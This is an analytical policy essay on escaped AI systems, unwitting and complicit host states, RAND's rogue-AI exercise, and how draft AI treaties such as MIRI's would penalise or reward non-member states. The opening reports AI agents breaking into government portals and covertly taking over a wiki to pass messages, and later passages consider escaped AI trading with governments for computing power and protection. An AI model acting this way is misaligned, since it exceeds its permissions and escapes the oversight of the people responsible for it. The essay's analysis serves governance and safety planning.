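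Governments have so far been the victims in these incidents. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026 and reached non-public files. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. Greenbaum (2026), in *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites*, describes similar intrusions in the United States.

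Private owners can be unwitting hosts too. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. This is closer to hosting than a break-in is, because the agents kept using the site. But the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the wiki hosted only their messages.

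Governments are poorly prepared to notice anything more serious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of an AI, and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends shared detection criteria and better tracking of computing resources. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argued that the ability to detect a loss of control still hadn't kept pace with what AI systems can do.

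An unwitting host offers an AI system only limited shelter, because it has no reason to protect the system after discovering it. Somebody also has to pay for the chips and electricity, so a system using a whole data centre should be much harder to overlook than one using two servers.

Penalties don't work on an unwitting host, because a government can't evict an AI system it hasn't noticed. In the earlier rule for evictions, its chance of success (q) is zero until somebody tells it about the system. Information could therefore raise q for an unwitting host, as police training does for a weak one. But a government that expected punishment for having hosted the system might keep quiet about finding it.

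Removing the system could harm the host country, even if its government wanted to do it. The most drastic measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and a government might hesitate to cut power to its own hospitals to protect another country. The countries under threat would then have to persuade it or violate its sovereignty.

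### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

A government that finds such a system on its servers may also have trouble proving that it didn't invite the system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that gives some idea of how Washington might react. The research organization RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

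In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they had not communicated with anyone.

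The four groups had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups ranged from one with one official and 11 analysts to one made up entirely of officials.

In the first round, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
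|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought the United States could not mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI. They therefore wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis and much faster attribution, including a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also identified steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

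Four runs of one scenario, played mostly by analysts, cannot establish what a real government would do. But the disagreement over China arose because responding to a state and responding to a rogue AI require opposite policies towards the same country. This doesn't depend on the fine details of the scenario and would be true in a real crisis too.

A state sheltering the AI, which the scenario did not include, would combine two rows of the table. Washington would need the host's cooperation to shut the system down but would also have reason to punish the host. A guilty host could claim to be a victim, and a government that had ordered an attack could blame an escaped AI. Both excuses lower p, the chance that anyone will establish the host's role. They also put innocent governments at risk, because an unwitting host would tell the same story.

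### Evidence that would help

Incident records could show whether AI systems look for hosts. METR, a research institute that investigates AI incidents, has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents acted against people's intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the most serious ones, including what drove the agents' behaviour. The logs could show whether an agent ever offered an outsider anything in return for computing power or protection. One clear attempt would make Shulman's scenario much more plausible. If no attempts appeared over a long period, that would be evidence against it, though weaker evidence for systems more capable than those in the record.

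RAND could test how governments would respond by running its exercise from the opposite side. Specialists on North Korea, Russia and Iran would play those governments and receive an offer from an escaped AI. Some groups could have the ability to cut off the AI's power, and some could hear that a rival had already accepted. If most groups tried to seize the system or sell its location, an alliance would look unlikely even among states outside the regime.

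The first real case would be more informative than any exercise. After an owner traced its system to a foreign data centre and told the government there, investigators could measure how long that government took to act. A government that shut the system down within days was probably an unwitting host. If it had the means to act but stalled for months, it had become a passive host, whatever it knew at the start.

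## How should an AI agreement treat the states that stay out?

Any agreement to limit AI would leave some states outside it, and those states could host work that members had banned. A company might move its researchers to one of them, or a member government might secretly pay for research there that it had promised not to do. The drafters therefore have to decide what a state should lose by staying out and gain by joining.

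The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty of 15 articles. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later. Members could keep using existing AI but would stop training more powerful models.

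### MIRI's terms for non-members

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To enforce these limits, members must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban in secret with a smaller cluster would be slow.

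| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Normally allowed, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Normally refused |
| Buying other chips made at 28 nanometres or finer | Unrestricted | Only with authorization |
| Renting AI chips in member countries | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring |

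Most modern phones and computers contain the kind of chips in the third row, so members could in principle cut off an outsider's supply of ordinary electronics as well as AI hardware.

Members must also keep their own people and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it or by supplying it with chips. This rule would cover a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. In a post about non-members, MIRI adds that researchers who move abroad to continue such work should still risk arrest, and that the coalition should pay for former AI developers to do safer research.

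If a state appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow the government. The draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could therefore attack a non-signatory for training a model with less computing power than DeepSeek used in 2024. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members do not have to police outsiders themselves, but must help the members that do, or at least not obstruct them.

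The rewards for joining are vaguer. MIRI's post suggests access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical assistance for poorer countries and help with the costs, but none of the 15 articles promises shared computing. The articles do let members own large clusters without fear of attack and have the United States and China pay the coalition's regular budget.

### Why partial membership might be enough

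Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI thinks a coalition could greatly extend that time by controlling chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced ones. Three South Korean and American companies dominate the specialized memory. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, outsiders could hardly replace this supply chain, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. The argument is stronger for chips than it was for centrifuges, which Kemp thinks almost any state could build from 1960s designs.

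Better algorithms could weaken these controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that now takes 16 H100s two years would take the same chips about three days. The draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. Outsiders would probably progress more slowly than the whole world does now, because most leading researchers work in countries expected to join.

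The draft also does little about models that already exist. Sixteen H100s can run one copy of DeepSeek-V3, so a host could run a stolen model of that size, or shelter a small unauthorized AI system, without exceeding the limit for unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that judgement is probably out of date.

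MIRI also hopes that governments will want to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* (a book that inspired the draft), argues that leaders who understood the danger would not build superintelligence, just as North Korea would not start a nuclear war. In terms of the decision rule, they would expect the harm to themselves (K) to outweigh any benefit. The page accepts that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10% if falling behind a rival seemed worse. MIRI would rely on threats to restrain such a government.

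### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Because the United States and China might never agree to lead, another proposal begins with middle powers, countries that cannot compete for superintelligence and would be at the mercy of whoever built it. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India alone would roughly meet both conditions, and the EU would bring in ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

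Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to attack in self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together so that a superpower couldn't easily single out one member for retaliation. The plan is for one superpower to eventually join in order to isolate the other.

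The 20% threshold has the same advantage as a joint offer to tax havens: no country has to bear the costs until enough others have signed. After that the coalition is more fragile, because the United States could offer each member a separate deal to leave, and heavy penalties for leaving might deter countries from joining. A superpower that expected to have superintelligence within a few years might also accept almost any economic loss to get it.

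### Sabotage for rivals and denial for pariah states

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because militaries want the capabilities they would have to give up. They expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power knows that its rivals will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. A rival might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its data centres or power stations with malware, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, and that governments can use it to demand inspections of each other's projects.

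For terrorists and small pariah states, the proposal relies on denying access to the technology. Sellers would need a licence for each advanced chip and would have to report its later movements. Software built into the chip could reveal which country the chip was in, or shut it down unless the supplier regularly renewed its permission to run.

This strategy helps with governments that trust nobody, because it doesn't depend on outsiders believing an offer. But a great power still has to believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it holds back. Under the strategy, any rival that considers a project too dangerous may sabotage it, so a government can't be sure how much restraint is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this uncertainty by having states make their escalation steps clear and distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

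### What would a state lose by staying out?

MIRI's draft would put strong pressure on Singapore and Malaysia, because they have large data centres and now buy chips lawfully. It would put much less pressure on Russia, Iran and North Korea, which already can't buy advanced AI chips freely. The draft's restrictions on ordinary chips might hurt these three states, but otherwise it relies on the threat of force or on new benefits.

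Lawful access to AI chips would be valuable to those three countries. But under the draft, the coalition would normally approve such sales but would not have to, and no member would be required to make them. Unless a member promised to supply chips, a state could join and still go without, as Libya and Iran did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft lets non-members rent computing, which gives them less reason to join. But the coalition could make clear that a state would lose this access for hosting banned research or stolen models, which would give even states that never join a reason not to host them. Scher and colleagues mention banning non-members from renting chips as a possible further step, but a ban from the beginning would leave the coalition without that threat.

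### What middle powers want

Some critics think that denying countries a technology creates the rivals it was supposed to prevent. Some evidence for this comes from *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch" over other countries' AI, which strengthened the case for building AI at home. The memo also discusses a possible group of middle powers that would use open models and varied hardware to avoid depending on either superpower.

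A group of outside states that bought AI from one another would resemble the proliferation rings that Braun and Chyba feared, although such trade is lawful and much less alarming than trade in bomb technology. The group may also be hard to build, because the Stanford memo finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Denying governments AI therefore seems more likely to make them want their own than to help them produce it, at least while a few companies control the chips.

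The memo also gives reason to doubt MIRI's hope that governments will join out of fear. In many middle powers and emerging economies, debates about AI focus on dependence on foreign companies and political subordination, and catastrophic risks have seemed remote by comparison. These countries want secure access to foreign AI, some capacity of their own, and models that work in their languages. The memo suggests that the United States could guarantee them access to its best models in return for safety commitments. That would probably appeal to more governments than a warning about extinction, but the United States might offer it only to countries that have something it wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

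### Can outsiders believe the offer?

According to the Stanford memo, other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Iran has reason to agree, because it lost sanctions relief in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that it was complying. Under MIRI's draft, other states would be asked to trust both Washington and Beijing.

Those two governments could amend the agreement without any other member's consent. A state that joined would tell them where its large clusters were and open the clusters to inspection. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. These rules stop a country from collecting chips as a member and then leaving to build superintelligence. They also make joining hard to reverse, so a member would lose more if promises made to it were broken, which is similar to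 the commitment problem Libya faced.

Members could back their promises by giving one another something to hold hostage. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. Forethought, a research organization, mentions putting American data centres where other countries could easily attack them. Switches shared only by the United States and China would do nothing for other states. Moving data centres to third countries seems most useful for smaller states, because it would give some of them power over the countries making the promises.

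### Would the last outsider grow rich?

If members banned profitable research, some of the business would move to the states still outside. Suppose that business is worth 120 a year, the outsiders share it equally, and the coalition imposes a penalty of 35 a year on each. With six outsiders, each receives 20 and does better by joining. But after three have joined, the other three receive 40 each and prefer to pay the penalty. The last outsider would receive the full 120, so persuading it to join would take a penalty of more than that.

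The coalition could avoid this by shrinking the business. If members refused to sell chips to outsiders or buy their AI services, and this cut the business from 120 to 30, the penalty of 35 would be enough even for the last state. The global minimum tax similarly reduces the business that tax havens can attract. MIRI's proposal and the middle-power proposal both include a ban on importing outsiders' AI services, though it would have little effect on a government that wanted powerful AI for its own military.

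Fear of superintelligence could make the last state outside an agreement easier to persuade. While several states are pursuing superintelligence, a state that stops does little to protect itself, because another may build it anyway, but the last state can remove the danger by stopping. Its leaders will see this as a reason to stop only if they believe in the danger, so MIRI's effort to convince governments could be most valuable with the last few holdouts.

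### Protectors and states that cannot comply

An agreement between the United States and China would include the two most powerful potential protectors of states that stay out. Under MIRI's draft, either could still shield an ally from a surprise inspection, because both must consent to one. Blocking the inspection could make an attack on the suspected site more likely, since the draft doesn't require members to get approval before attacking. The two governments would review the attack afterwards, but they decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

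Russia could use its Security Council veto and nuclear weapons to protect itself or North Korea, but it has few AI chips to give away. The middle-power coalition would have a worse problem, because both superpowers could be outside it and protecting other states that stay out. Secret sabotage may work better than open penalties against a protected host, since the protector is under less pressure to respond to an act nobody admits to.

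A weak state might join in good faith and still fail to find all the clusters on its territory. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, even though the timetable in its appendix allows until the second year for the smallest. Such a state needs inspectors and equipment more than threats, just as a government trying to evict an armed group needs police. MIRI's post proposes technical assistance, and the draft's appendix suggests that governments could pay owners to hand over their chips. Chips that shut themselves down would also help, though Scher and colleagues warn that existing chips' security might not withstand a determined state and that owners could refuse to install the software this requires.

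### The use of force

The book's website credits nuclear treaties and their enforcement with preventing a large nuclear war. The website and the draft both cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for attacking AI facilities. But the strikes made Iran's nuclear programme harder to inspect. An AI project would be even harder to inspect after an attack, because its owners could keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere and run them on other chips.

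An attack could also start a war, especially if the outsider had nuclear weapons. The draft acknowledges that force is harmful and could escalate. The website says even a war would be acceptable if a defiant state chose to escalate, which is consistent with its claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. But a government that puts the risk at 5% may think war with Russia is more dangerous, and Russia could guess this. Nuclear-armed states might therefore doubt the threat of attack, even if small states believed it. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks could disable a project with less risk.

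### The diplomacy of November 2026

Governments are far from any of these plans. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in November 2026. Scher and colleagues imagine their agreement beginning with a joint declaration in which the two leaders promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The talks could be a first step towards something like it, but for now they include no reward for other states that cooperate, or any warning of what states would lose by refusing.

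Britain wants a broader agreement. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The main elements of Britain's proposal, the Manchester Compact, are that people must be able to step in, incidents must be reported, and independent bodies must check that systems are safe (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain is putting this international effort ahead of its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

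Those three elements are duties rather than benefits, with no announced penalty for states that refuse them. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a compact among its members could bring in the main protectors. But Iran and North Korea are not members, and neither are Singapore and Malaysia, whose data centres a thief or an escaped AI system might use.

Incident reporting could become a useful offer to states outside the agreement. If members warned any government that an unauthorized AI system was running on its territory, a government that hadn't noticed could act. Members would give up little by sharing the warning, and the government receiving it wouldn't have to rely on a promise about the future. Members would also need to promise not to punish governments that promptly reported such systems.
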